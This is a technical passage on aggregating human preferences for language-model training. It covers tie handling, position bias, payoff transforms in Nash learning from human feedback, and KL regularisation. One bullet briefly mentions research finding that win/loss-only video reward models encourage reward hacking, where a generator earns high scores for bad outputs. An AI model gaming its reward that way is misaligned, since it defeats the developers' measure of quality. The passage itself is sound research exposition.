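An example from Munos and colleagues shows this well. They describe three types of people, each of whom has a strict preference about only one pair of responses and a score of 1/2 on the others. Suppose that the three types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, and read 1/2 as indifference:

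| Majority | Strictly in favour | Strictly against | Half credit | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ over y₁ | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 1 |
| y₁ over y₃ | 30% | 0% | 0.65 | 1 |
| y₃ over y₂ | 20% | 0% | 0.60 | 1 |

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Counting "no preference" as half a win for each response therefore makes the model output y₁ 20% of the time, y₂ 30% and y₃ 50%. Discarding those annotations makes every win unanimous, so the margins are equal and the model outputs each response a third of the time.

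Real tie rates also differ between pairs, though by less. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, but 21.1% among those with close results. Suppose a cycle has three equal margins under half credit, with the higher tie rate on one pair and the lower rate on the other two. Discarding ties would change the mixture from a third on each response to 36%, 32% and 32%. Tie rates for individual responses could vary more than these averages over many prompts.

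### Ties in reward models

For reward-based training, even the choice between half credit and discarding can determine whether the Condorcet winner comes first. Suppose that equally many people compare each pair below:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| x and z | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| y and z | 65% | 35% | 0% |

The Condorcet winner is x. With half credit for ties, x's average Borda score is 0.51 + 0.60 = 1.11 and y's is 0.49 + 0.65 = 1.14, so a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks y first. If the developer drops the tied labels from the loss, the few remaining labels comparing x with z all favor x, and x ranks first by about 0.24. Discarding ties isn't better in general, because if x and y swap their results against z, x ranks first with half credit and second with discarding.

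Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model treat a tie as a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds both into DPO. The difference d is the reward of x minus the reward of y.

The Rao-Kupper model (1967) assumes that judges can't perceive small differences, so they declare a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. The probability that x wins is σ(d − α), the probability that y wins is σ(−d − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie.

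Davidson's model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. It has a constant ν that controls how common ties are:

P(x wins) = e^d / (e^d + 1 + 2ν e^(d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(d/2) / (e^d + 1 + 2ν e^(d/2))

The odds of a win for x against a win for y are then e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With α = 0 or ν = 0, ties have probability zero and both extensions reduce to Bradley-Terry. Fitting each model to the 30–20–50 example gives these leads for *a*:

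| Model | Reward of *a* minus reward of *b* |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, half credit | 0.20 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.27 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties discarded | 0.41 |
| Davidson | 0.41 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analyze the difference between the first two rows in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model, but that the form forces a choice and indifferent annotators choose at random. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices gets the sign of every reward difference right but underestimates its size, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), where θ = e^α.

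Neither extension makes reward-based training Condorcet consistent. In the five-person colour example nobody is indifferent, so both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when fitted and rank red above blue. When there are ties, the best fit of Davidson's model matches each response's wins plus half its ties. The proof that Bradley-Terry follows Borda order therefore also shows that Davidson's model ranks responses by their half-credit Borda scores. In the example with x, y and z, it also puts y first.

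The extensions also teach the model to recognise ties. Chen and colleagues took pairs of translations with nearly equal scores on an automatic quality measure and labelled them as ties. DPO trained without these pairs usually predicted a near-certain winner for similar pairs. Discarding a tie is harmless when the pair has other, decisive labels, but here the model had to extrapolate from other pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, also reports that plain Bradley-Terry often assigns sizeable reward differences to tied pairs.

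In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made its translations and summaries worse. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions avoided this decline and stayed closer to the reference policy at a similar level of performance. Liu, Ge and Zhu also found gains from modelling ties, but they had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to label ties. One model labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties and the other labelled 3,553, so the labels depended heavily on which model was used.

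Other recent results are mixed:

- *SoliReward* (2025) argues that training a video reward model only on wins and losses encourages reward hacking, where a generator earns high scores for bad outputs. Its loss also penalises reward differences between tied samples.
- *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, turns each tied pair into two examples with opposite winners, which amounts to half credit. It reports smoother training and more consistent gains.
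- *RENEW* (2026) compares discarding ties with labelling them 0.5 in three puzzle environments and finds small, inconsistent differences.
- Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied ratings of whole models. Chatbot Arena's update rule treats a draw as one win and one loss, which pulls the two ratings together. Ignoring draws instead improved predictions of later results by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though those results included draws.

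These experiments show that tie labels can improve or worsen a reward model's predictions. That is separate from how the method combines people's votes, and none of the experiments tests whether the trained model selects a Condorcet winner.

### Position bias in forced choices

Corollary 1.1 fails if indifferent annotators favour one response. In the 30–20–50 example, *b* wins the recorded vote if more than 60% of the indifferent annotators choose it. This could happen if *b* always appears second and they tend to choose the response they read last.

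Evidence of such a bias in humans is weak. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Even if position caused the whole difference, a bias of that size would only halve *a*'s ten-point lead. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a dataset of nearly 28,000 comparisons with the responses in random order, and humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the order reversed and found that human judgements were more than 90% consistent on average. But its annotators could decline to pick a winner, so this result doesn't show how indifferent people behave when they have to choose.

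Language models used as judges have a much larger bias. This matters for NLHF because Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a language model's judgements. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders and made them pick a winner each time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. A developer who runs both orders and averages the results again gives each response half credit whenever the winner changes.

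Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the responses. If each response appears second in half of the comparisons, any preference for the second position cancels out among indifferent annotators. Randomising doesn't remove a preference for some feature of the response itself, such as its length.

Randomizing the order also doesn't fully protect the majority if position sways people who have a slight preference. Suppose two thirds of *a*'s supporters prefer it only slightly and choose whichever response comes second, as the undecided people do, while all of *b*'s supporters choose *b*. Then 10% of people reliably choose *a*, 20% reliably choose *b*, and the other 70% split evenly. The recorded share for *a* is 45%, so *b* wins.

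Perception researchers have two models of this kind of bias. In the indecision model, which *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* applies to forced choices, observers guess only when undecided, and the bias affects only those guesses. In a signal-detection model, the bias shifts the point at which an observer switches from one answer to the other, so it also affects observers with weak evidence for one side. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted both models to 19 sets of responses that showed a bias, and the signal-detection model did better on 18. Judging texts may differ from judging simple images, but the result gives reason to doubt that position bias affects only indifferent annotators.

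### What data would settle the question

The most useful experiment would let people answer "no preference" and then ask those who did to choose anyway, with the order randomised. Half credit gives the right shares if these people split evenly, while discarding their answers does so if they split in the same ratio as everyone else, which is 60 to 40 in the example. By Lee's rule of thumb, telling a 60–40 split from an even one with 90% probability takes about 2.63/0.1² = 263 choices by undecided people.

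Each person should also see the pair again later in the opposite order. Someone who picks the same response both times probably has a slight preference, while someone who picks the same position both times is only guessing. Slight preferences may be common. When annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave two responses the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

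The form should also ask why a person has no preference. A single "no preference" button records people who judge the responses equal the same way as people who express no judgement. Holliday and colleagues leave the second group out of the count. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping ties as a separate label. With separate counts, a developer can apply either coding later.

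If the undecided people in the example actually had stable preferences and more than 60% of them favoured *b*, *b* would be the true majority choice, and both half credit and discarding would select the wrong response.

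## Whether a different payoff keeps the guarantee when there are ties

Once a developer has decided how to record "no preference", every pair of responses has a preference share, and ordinary NLHF uses that share as the first player's payoff. Shi and colleagues ask which other payoffs would work. In their generalised game the first player receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where the payoff transform Ψ can be any function that turns a share into a number:

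π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) ]

Setting Ψ(t) = t gives ordinary NLHF. Adding a constant to Ψ has no effect, because every score changes by the same amount. For many other choices of Ψ, the game is no longer symmetric between the two players, so "Nash solution" here means a policy for the first player with the highest guaranteed score. A policy's guaranteed score is its score against the opponent's best reply.

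Shi and colleagues assume that no two responses tie and find the exact condition on Ψ for three properties. Smith consistency means that every Nash solution gives only responses in the Smith set.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistency, and only mixed solutions when there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
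| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |

The conditions for mixing and Smith consistency also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2, so a share close to 1/2 gives a payoff close to Ψ(1/2).

### Selecting the Condorcet winner

The proof that the Condorcet condition is sufficient follows the earlier one for ordinary NLHF. If y* is a Condorcet winner, always giving y* guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2). Every other response earns less than Ψ(1/2) against y*, so any other policy does too. Always giving y* is therefore the only Nash solution.

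A case with two responses shows that the condition is also necessary. Suppose a share t above 1/2 prefers y₁ to y₂. If Ψ(1 − t) were at least Ψ(1/2), always giving y₂ would guarantee Ψ(1/2), and always giving y₁ can't guarantee more. If Ψ(t) were below Ψ(1/2), always giving y₁ would get its lowest payoff against y₂, and the first player could raise the guaranteed payoff by occasionally giving y₂.

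Ψ doesn't have to be increasing. A 55% majority could have a higher payoff than a 95% majority, and a win doesn't even need a higher payoff than a draw. Shi and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness. A learned preference model in effect distorts the true shares, but even if its estimate of every majority's size is wrong, the result doesn't change as long as each estimated share is on the correct side of 1/2.

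### What a disagreement is worth

The sum Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is the first player's total payoff from playing the winning response against the losing one and vice versa. Comparing it with 2Ψ(1/2) shows whether the average payoff is higher or lower when the players choose different responses than when they choose the same one.

If disagreements give at least as high a payoff as agreements, the first player can get at least Ψ(1/2) at any equilibrium by copying the opponent's strategy. A response that loses to another response can't guarantee Ψ(1/2) on its own, so the model never gives it every time. Without ties, every response other than a Condorcet winner loses to another response, which proves that the mixing condition is sufficient.

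If disagreements have a lower average payoff than ties, a policy that mixes the three responses in a cycle averages less than Ψ(1/2). A fourth response that loses very narrowly to all three can then have a higher payoff, and the model may give it every time. This argument relies on continuity, because the losses must be narrow enough to barely reduce the fourth response's payoff. No loss is that narrow if Ψ drops suddenly just below 1/2.

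Smith consistency also fails when the payoff for disagreements is too high. Suppose the part of a win rate above 1/2 counts double, so that Ψ(t) = t up to 1/2 and 2t − 1/2 above it. Suppose also that there are two three-way cycles of responses, each with 80–20 majorities, and that every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 51 to 49. When both players mix evenly over the same cycle, the first player's average payoff is (0.5 + 1.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. An upper response gets 0.52 against a lower one, and a lower response gets 0.49 against an upper one. The first player therefore does best by using the same cycle as the opponent, while the opponent does best by using a different cycle from the first player. At equilibrium, the model gives responses from the lower cycle 42% of the time.

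Shi and colleagues also give a discontinuous payoff, with one value for any loss, a higher one for a draw and a still higher one for any win. It is Smith consistent even if the three values are unevenly spaced. A 49–51 loss gets the same payoff as a 20–80 loss, so a narrow loser has no advantage over a heavy one.

### Log-odds, and models that favour the first response

The payoff Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) meets the Smith condition because the log-odds of t and 1 − t sum to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the payoff equals the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's choice then does not affect which response is best for the first player, so the game reduces to maximising reward, as in RLHF.

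The two methods can select different winners when preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry. In the five-person colour example, the reward model has to give each colour one score, and it scores red 0.31 higher than blue. The log-odds game uses the red–blue comparison directly, where blue leads by log(3/2) ≈ 0.41, so it selects blue. A unanimous preference, like red over green here, has infinite log-odds, so the developer would have to cap the payoff.

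For a learned model, the Smith condition requires that its estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1. Munos and colleagues assume this in their theory, but Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including their own, don't guarantee it. A network that reads both responses as one text can react to their order. The ranking model in *LLM-Blender* (2023) is such a network, and it is trained on shuffled orders, which encourages consistency but doesn't ensure it. Language models used as judges can be much less consistent. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of mathematical proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. If it chose the wrong proof in all other cases, the two directions sum to about 1.85 (0.949 + 0.902).

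A much smaller bias can stop the equilibrium from selecting the Condorcet winner. Suppose 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and the model adds 0.05 to its estimate for whichever response comes first. It then estimates 0.56 for y₁ over y₂ and 0.54 for y₂ over y₁. If the developer also fixes P(y ≻ y) at 1/2, giving a different response from the opponent always scores higher than giving the same one, and the equilibrium gives y₁ only 40% of the time. The fixed value causes the problem. If the model also scored each response at 0.55 against itself, the bias would add the same constant to every payoff and have no effect. Averaging the estimates from both orders also solves the problem, since it restores the estimate for y₁ over y₂ to 0.51.

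Another solution is to build the symmetry into the network. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) turns each response into a vector of 16 numbers and combines the two vectors so that swapping them reverses the sign of the result. A sigmoid then converts the result into a probability, so the probabilities for the two orders always sum to 1 and a response scores 1/2 against itself. This doesn't make the majorities correct, though. The individual models agreed with the benchmark's reference judgements on only 74% to 75% of comparisons.

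### The same results with ties

The Condorcet condition remains necessary and sufficient. The proof of sufficiency uses only comparisons with y*, which never ties, and the two-response examples that show necessity contain no ties.

The Smith condition still works with ties, for similar reasons. If disagreements give exactly the same payoff as matches, a policy's average payoff against itself is Ψ(1/2). The earlier proof for ordinary NLHF then holds with Ψ(1/2) in place of 1/2, because it relies only on members of the Smith set strictly beating everything outside it. The discontinuous payoff with separate values for losses, draws and wins also remains Smith consistent.

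No choice of Ψ preserves the mixing result when there are ties. If there are only two responses and they tie, every policy is a Nash solution, including one that always gives the same response. The same is true in ordinary NLHF.

More generally, suppose that y* is a weak Condorcet winner and Ψ meets the Condorcet condition. Always giving y* guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), since y* never scores below 1/2 against any response. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can always give y*, which limits every response to a payoff of at most Ψ(1/2), so always giving y* is a Nash solution. Every Condorcet-consistent payoff is therefore also weakly Condorcet consistent, and none of them forces the model to vary its answers when an unbeaten response exists. The mixing condition still ensures a weaker result, that all solutions are mixed when every response loses to some other response.

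Shi and colleagues also infer that a Smith-consistent game gives a mixed policy whenever the Smith set has more than one member. This inference fails with ties too. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *a* ties with *c*, the Smith set has three members, but always giving *a* is a solution.

### Every symmetric payoff leaves c in the chain

Voting theorists knew of the payoffs that meet the Smith condition long before NLHF. Fishburn defined a family of them in 1984, and Brandl, Brandt and Stricker call these maximal lottery schemes in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (2018). Each scheme applies a function τ to the margin, counted in votes, and uses the result as the payoff in the game. The function must never decrease, and it must satisfy τ(1) = 1 and τ(−m) = −τ(m). If τ is Ψ minus Ψ(1/2), the last requirement is the same as the Smith condition. Shi and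 colleagues allow slightly more payoffs, since their Ψ can fall as a majority grows.

In the chain, any such scheme gives *b* zero probability and *c* a probability of at most τ(a, b) / (τ(a, b) + τ(b, c)), where τ(x, y) is the transformed margin of x over y. Both terms are positive, so transforming the payoff can change this limit but can't lower it to zero and exclude *c*.

The table compares four payoffs on the chain and on a cycle from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker. In the cycle, 49 people rank *c, a, b*, 48 rank *a, b, c* and 3 rank *b, c, a*. So *a* beats *b* by 97 to 3, *b* beats *c* by 51 to 49, and *c* beats *a* by 52 to 48.

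| Payoff | Chain: most that *c* can get | Cycle: *a* | Cycle: *b* | Cycle: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only who wins | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Raw margin | 80% | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| Log-odds | 81% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Margin cubed | 98% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A payoff that counts only who wins selects *b* a third of the time, although 97 of the 100 people prefer *a* to *b*. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that the raw margin is the only payoff in the family that always gives an efficient lottery. A lottery is inefficient if another lottery is better for at least one person and no worse for anyone. A lottery is better for a person if it is at least as likely to reach every level of their ranking and more likely to reach some level. In one of their examples, five people rank nine options, and counting only who wins gives each option a probability of one ninth. But every person ranks each of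 *g*, *h* and *i* directly below a different one of *d*, *e* and *f*, so all five would be better off if the probability of *g*, *h* and *i* moved to *d*, *e* and *f*.

Failures like this seem to be rare. None occurred in the same paper's simulations on randomly generated electorates, where the raw margin and the win-only payoff almost always gave positive probability to the same options. The case for the raw margin is therefore mainly one of principle. Brandl and Brandt add that cubing the margins keeps composition-consistency but loses population-consistency, the axiom about merging electorates.

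When there is a tie, a person can also gain by answering falsely under every scheme in the family. Suppose one person ranks *a, b, c*, another ranks *c, a, b*, and a third puts *b* first and is indifferent between *a* and *c*. This is a chain with a tie between *a* and *c*, so *b* gets no probability. If the third person claims to prefer *c* to *a*, the three options form a cycle with equal margins and *b* gets a third of the probability.

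### A payoff that counts only losses

The Condorcet condition allows a win to pay no more than a draw. The simplest continuous payoff of this kind is

Ψ(t) = min(t, 1/2)

Shi and colleagues don't discuss it, and the arguments about it here come straight from the definitions rather than from a published theorem.

When at least one response is unbeaten, the Nash solutions of this game are exactly the lotteries over unbeaten responses. No payoff exceeds 1/2, and an unbeaten response earns 1/2 against everything, so any lottery over unbeaten responses guarantees the maximum. If a policy gives some response y with probability w > 0, and y loses to z, then the policy earns at most 1/2 − w(1/2 − P(y ≻ z)) against z. This is below 1/2, so the policy isn't a solution.

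In the chain, only *a* is unbeaten, so the model gives *a* every time. This is the same result that weak dominance gave earlier, but this payoff doesn't need a separate step to discard equilibria. When two unbeaten responses tie, the payoff still allows any mixture of them.

The cost appears when every response loses to something. Take an 80–20 cycle among y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a fourth response that loses to each of them by 49 to 51. The first player's payoffs are:

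| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| y₃ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| y₄ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Always giving y₄ guarantees a payoff of 0.49. Against an opponent who mixes evenly over the cycle, y₁, y₂ and y₃ each get 0.40, so any policy that uses them guarantees less than 0.49. The only solution is therefore to give y₄ every time, even though it is outside the Smith set and loses to every other response. Ordinary NLHF instead gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a third of the time each.

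y₄ has some appeal as a compromise because it never loses badly, while each of the others does. But the same calculation selects y₄ whenever its share against each rival is above 40%, so the model could give y₄ every time even if 59% of people preferred each alternative to it.

If each person's ranking is consistent, the majorities around a three-way cycle can't all be 80–20. They can all be at most two to one, but the problem remains even then, because the cycle guarantees a payoff of only 0.44. Suppose 49% of people rank y₄ first, everyone else ranks it last, and opinion on the other three responses is split evenly among the rankings that form a cycle. Those three are then clones of one another. A model choosing only between y₁ and y₄ would always give y₁, which 51% prefer. If y₂ and y₃ are added, the model always gives y₄, even though y₂ and y₃ could be paraphrases of y₁.

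This payoff is closely related to voting theory's minimax rule, or Simpson–Kramer rule, which selects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. Like the losses-only game, minimax selects exactly the unbeaten options when there are any, and it can choose an option outside the Smith set. Unlike minimax, the game allows mixtures. In the 100-person cycle, minimax picks *c*, whose worst result is 49 to 51, while the game gives *c* 66% of the time, *a* 33% and *b* 1%. Mixing also makes the game slightly less prone to choosing outside the Smith set. With the 80–20 cycle, minimax picks y₄ whenever its share against each rival is above 20%, while the game does so only above 40%.

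A payoff that is continuous at 1/2 cannot both exclude *c* from the chain and stay inside the Smith set, because Smith consistency would make it symmetric and every symmetric payoff permits *c*. A discontinuous payoff can do both. One example is the pass–fail payoff, where Ψ(t) = 1 if t is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. As before, whenever unbeaten responses exist, its solutions are the lotteries over them.

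It is also Smith consistent. If the opponent's equilibrium policy gives some response in the Smith set, the first player earns strictly more by giving that response than by giving any response outside the set. If the opponent's policy never gives a response in the set, every response in the set earns 1 against it. A Nash solution must then guarantee 1. Only unbeaten responses can do this, and they all belong to the Smith set.

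The pass–fail payoff gives up efficiency, since the nine-option example applies to it too. It is also fragile near a tie. This table shows how often the model gives *a* in the chain when the tie between *a* and *c* is exact and when it is off by a tenth of a percentage point:

| Share preferring *a* to *c* | Raw share | Losses only | Pass–fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
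| 49.9% | 20% | 98% | 33% |

At 49.9% the three responses form a cycle. Under the losses-only payoff, each response's probability is inversely proportional to the size of its defeat, so *a* keeps almost all of the probability. The pass–fail payoff counts *a*'s narrow defeat the same as any other. A learned preference model will almost never output exactly 1/2, so under the pass–fail payoff an estimation error in the wrong direction would cut the probability of *a* by two thirds.

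## How regularisation toward the starting model breaks ties

In the chain of twenty annotators, ordinary NLHF permits any mixture of *a* and *c* that gives *a* at least 20% of the time, but training has to end with one policy. Published NLHF methods usually penalise the model for departing from the reference policy ρ, and the penalised game has exactly one solution. Developers add the penalty to keep training stable, but it also breaks ties in favour of responses the starting model already tended to produce.

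### The penalised game

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies are equal and positive otherwise:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/ρ(x))

Both players pay it, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ KL(π′‖ρ)

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Suppose the first player had two different optimal policies. In a zero-sum game, both would be best replies to the same opponent. An even mixture of them would win as often as they do on average, but its penalty would be lower than their average penalty because KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore do better than at least one of them, which contradicts both being best replies. This argument holds whether or not responses tie. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*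 (2026), all the game-theoretic NLHF algorithms it discusses aim to find this equilibrium.

Holliday and colleagues write the solution as a fixed point:

π(x) = ρ(x) exp(m(x)/2τ) / Z

Here m(x) is the average margin of x against π itself, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with the same average margin keep the odds they had under ρ. If their average margins differ, a smaller τ gives that difference more weight in their odds.

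### Which maximal lottery the limit selects

As τ falls to zero, the penalised game approaches the ordinary one. Holliday and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.16 that, for any sequence of τ values shrinking to zero, some subsequence of the solutions converges, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is a maximal lottery. The proposition does not establish which maximal lottery is the limit, or whether different subsequences can have different limits.

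A stronger result is that the solutions converge to the maximal lottery closest to ρ in KL divergence. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) states this rule for zero-sum games in general and tests it numerically. For the preference game, the proof here requires only the fixed-point formula and Proposition 2.16.

Let π be the solution for some τ, and let q be any policy. Taking logarithms in the fixed-point formula gives log(π(x)/ρ(x)) = m(x)/2τ − log Z. Average this over q, average it over π, and subtract:

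Σ (q(x) − π(x)) log(π(x)/ρ(x)) = M(q, π)/2τ

M(q, π) is q's average margin over π, and π's margin over itself is zero. By the definition of KL divergence, the left-hand side equals KL(q‖ρ) − KL(π‖ρ) − KL(q‖π), so

KL(q‖ρ) = KL(π‖ρ) + KL(q‖π) + M(q, π)/2τ

If q is a maximal lottery, the last term is at least zero, so KL(π‖ρ) ≤ KL(q‖ρ). *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent inequality as a lemma about its training algorithm. This inequality holds at every τ, so it also holds in the limit. The limit is itself a maximal lottery, and no other is closer to ρ. Since the maximal lotteries form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex, only one maximal lottery can be closest to ρ. All the subsequences therefore have the same limit.

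In the chain, the closest maximal lottery drops *b* and keeps the reference policy's odds between *a* and *c*, unless that would give *a* less than 20%. A uniform reference policy gives 50% *a* and 50% *c*. A reference policy that favours *c* over *a* by 99 to 1 gives 20% *a* and 80% *c*.

The rule also affects the result in the four-person colour example, where red ties with blue but does better than blue against green. With a uniform reference policy, DPO strongly favours red, while NLHF produces red and blue half the time each in the limit. The comparison with green doesn't affect NLHF's result because any mixture of red and blue is a maximal lottery.

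Using the starting model to break ties treats all annotators alike and always gives a definite answer, but that answer need not reflect what people want. In the chain, it can lead the trained model to give *c* 80% of the time, although *a* does at least as well as *c* in every comparison. It also doesn't ensure variety. If two responses tie and the starting model gives one of them 99.9% of the time, so does the trained model.

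### Near-ties

With two responses, the fixed-point formula reduces to

π(a)/π(b) = (ρ(a)/ρ(b)) · exp(margin/2τ)

where the margin is that of *a* over *b*. At an exact tie the exponential equals 1, so training leaves the odds alone at any τ. A majority multiplies the starting odds by a finite number, which may not be enough to put the winner ahead.

Munos and colleagues tried τ values of 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005 and reported results for 0.008. At that value, a response that starts out 1,000 times less likely than its rival needs a margin of 2 × 0.008 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.11 to reach even odds. The table gives the share of people who must prefer a response for it to catch up:

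| Starting disadvantage | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.008 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times less likely | 51.2% | 51.8% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 times | 53.5% | 55.5% | 63.8% |
| A million times | 56.9% | 61.1% | 77.6% |
| A trillion times | 63.8% | 72.1% | Impossible |

Large disadvantages are common because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues found that Mistral Nemo put almost all its probability on one of four responses and about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ on another. If these were the only two responses and everyone preferred the less likely one, a model trained at τ = 0.01 would still produce it only about 11% of the time.

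With a fixed reference policy and a positive τ, NLHF is not strictly Condorcet consistent. It never returns the Condorcet winner with certainty if ρ gives any other response positive probability, and it may return another response more often than the winner. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues make the related point that the penalised solution no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every other policy.

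The KL equation limits the damage. Suppose q always gives one response y, so that KL(q‖ρ) = log(1/ρ(y)). Neither of the other KL terms can be negative, and therefore

M(y, π) ≤ 2τ log(1/ρ(y))

No response can beat the trained model by more than this, however many responses there are. At τ = 0.008, a response with a starting probability of one in a thousand can beat the model by a margin of at most 0.11.

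Suppose a Condorcet winner y* beats every rival by a margin of at least δ. Its margin over the trained model is at least δ times the probability that the model gives a different response. That probability is therefore at most 2τ log(1/ρ(y*))/δ, which goes to zero as τ does. Ties among the rivals don't affect the bound.

Regularisation helps near a tie because the model shifts gradually, rather than switching completely, as support for *a* passes 50%. With even starting odds and τ = 0.008, a 51% majority gets its preferred response about 78% of the time. Regularisation also limits the effect of a lead that arises by chance. With 10,001 people sampled from an evenly split population, a response with the average lead would get about 62% of the probability instead of all of it.

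### Choosing τ

Lowering τ brings the solution closer to Condorcet consistency but can make training unstable. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), a method for solving the penalised game. Their best results came from settings that correspond to a τ of about 0.0007, but performance fell quickly after six rounds. Training needed a τ of about 0.03 to stay stable for longer. A response that starts 1,000 times less likely needs 50.5% support to reach even odds at the lower value and 73% at the higher one. The lower value did not cause this drop in performance with Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers suspect that Llama was more delicate because it had already been through extensive post-training.

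Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, found the same tension in Kuhn poker, a very small card game with many equilibria. Weakening a fixed penalty moved the solution toward the equilibrium that theory predicts, but below a certain strength the policy began to cycle instead of settling.

A large τ has drawbacks too. With only two responses and τ = 1/8, the value that guarantees monotonicity for complete rankings, training could change their odds by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. A response that starts 100 times less likely than the other would remain less likely even if everyone preferred it.

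### Training real models with Nash-MD

Holliday and colleagues tested whether training reaches the penalised solution. They used Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed for the penalised game, with τ = 0.01. For each of three base models, they calculated the solution for all the CoVal profiles and kept the profiles where it differed noticeably from the reference policy, which were 215 for Qwen2.5, 221 for Qwen3 and 279 for Mistral Nemo. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each profile for 300 steps.

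The trained probabilities agreed well with the theory overall, though less closely than in the DPO runs. In the extreme outliers, annotators strongly supported a response that the base model almost never gave. The theoretical probability of that response was near 1, but Nash-MD moved probability to a different response that had started out more likely.

Holliday and colleagues couldn't remove the outliers by changing the training settings. More exploration and higher learning rates often made the agreement worse, and runs of 1,000 steps did not consistently fix the largest discrepancies. A likely cause is that training reinforces the responses that do well among those sampled from the model, so a response that almost never appears gets almost no reinforcement, however popular it would be.

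A strongly supported response can therefore get a low probability either because the penalised solution assigns it one or because training fails to reach a solution that favours it. The outliers are of the second kind, so a developer can't rule them out by checking the fixed-point formula. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the poor match raises concerns about using the theoretical virtues of NLHF to justify Nash-MD in practice.

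The convergence theorem for Nash-MD is consistent with these results. Munos and colleagues prove that after t idealised steps, the KL divergence between the penalised solution and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)). At τ = 0.01 and t = 300, this bound is about 266, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about eight million steps. Actual training can converge much faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

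### Updating the reference policy

Instead of lowering τ, a developer can solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy and repeat. COMAL, by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, works this way. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines the penalised game for an arbitrary reference policy, so the reference can change during training.

With two responses, each round multiplies the odds by exp(margin/2τ), so ten rounds at τ = 0.08 have the same effect as one round at τ = 0.008. Any majority eventually wins, whatever the starting odds. If the responses are exactly tied, the odds never change.

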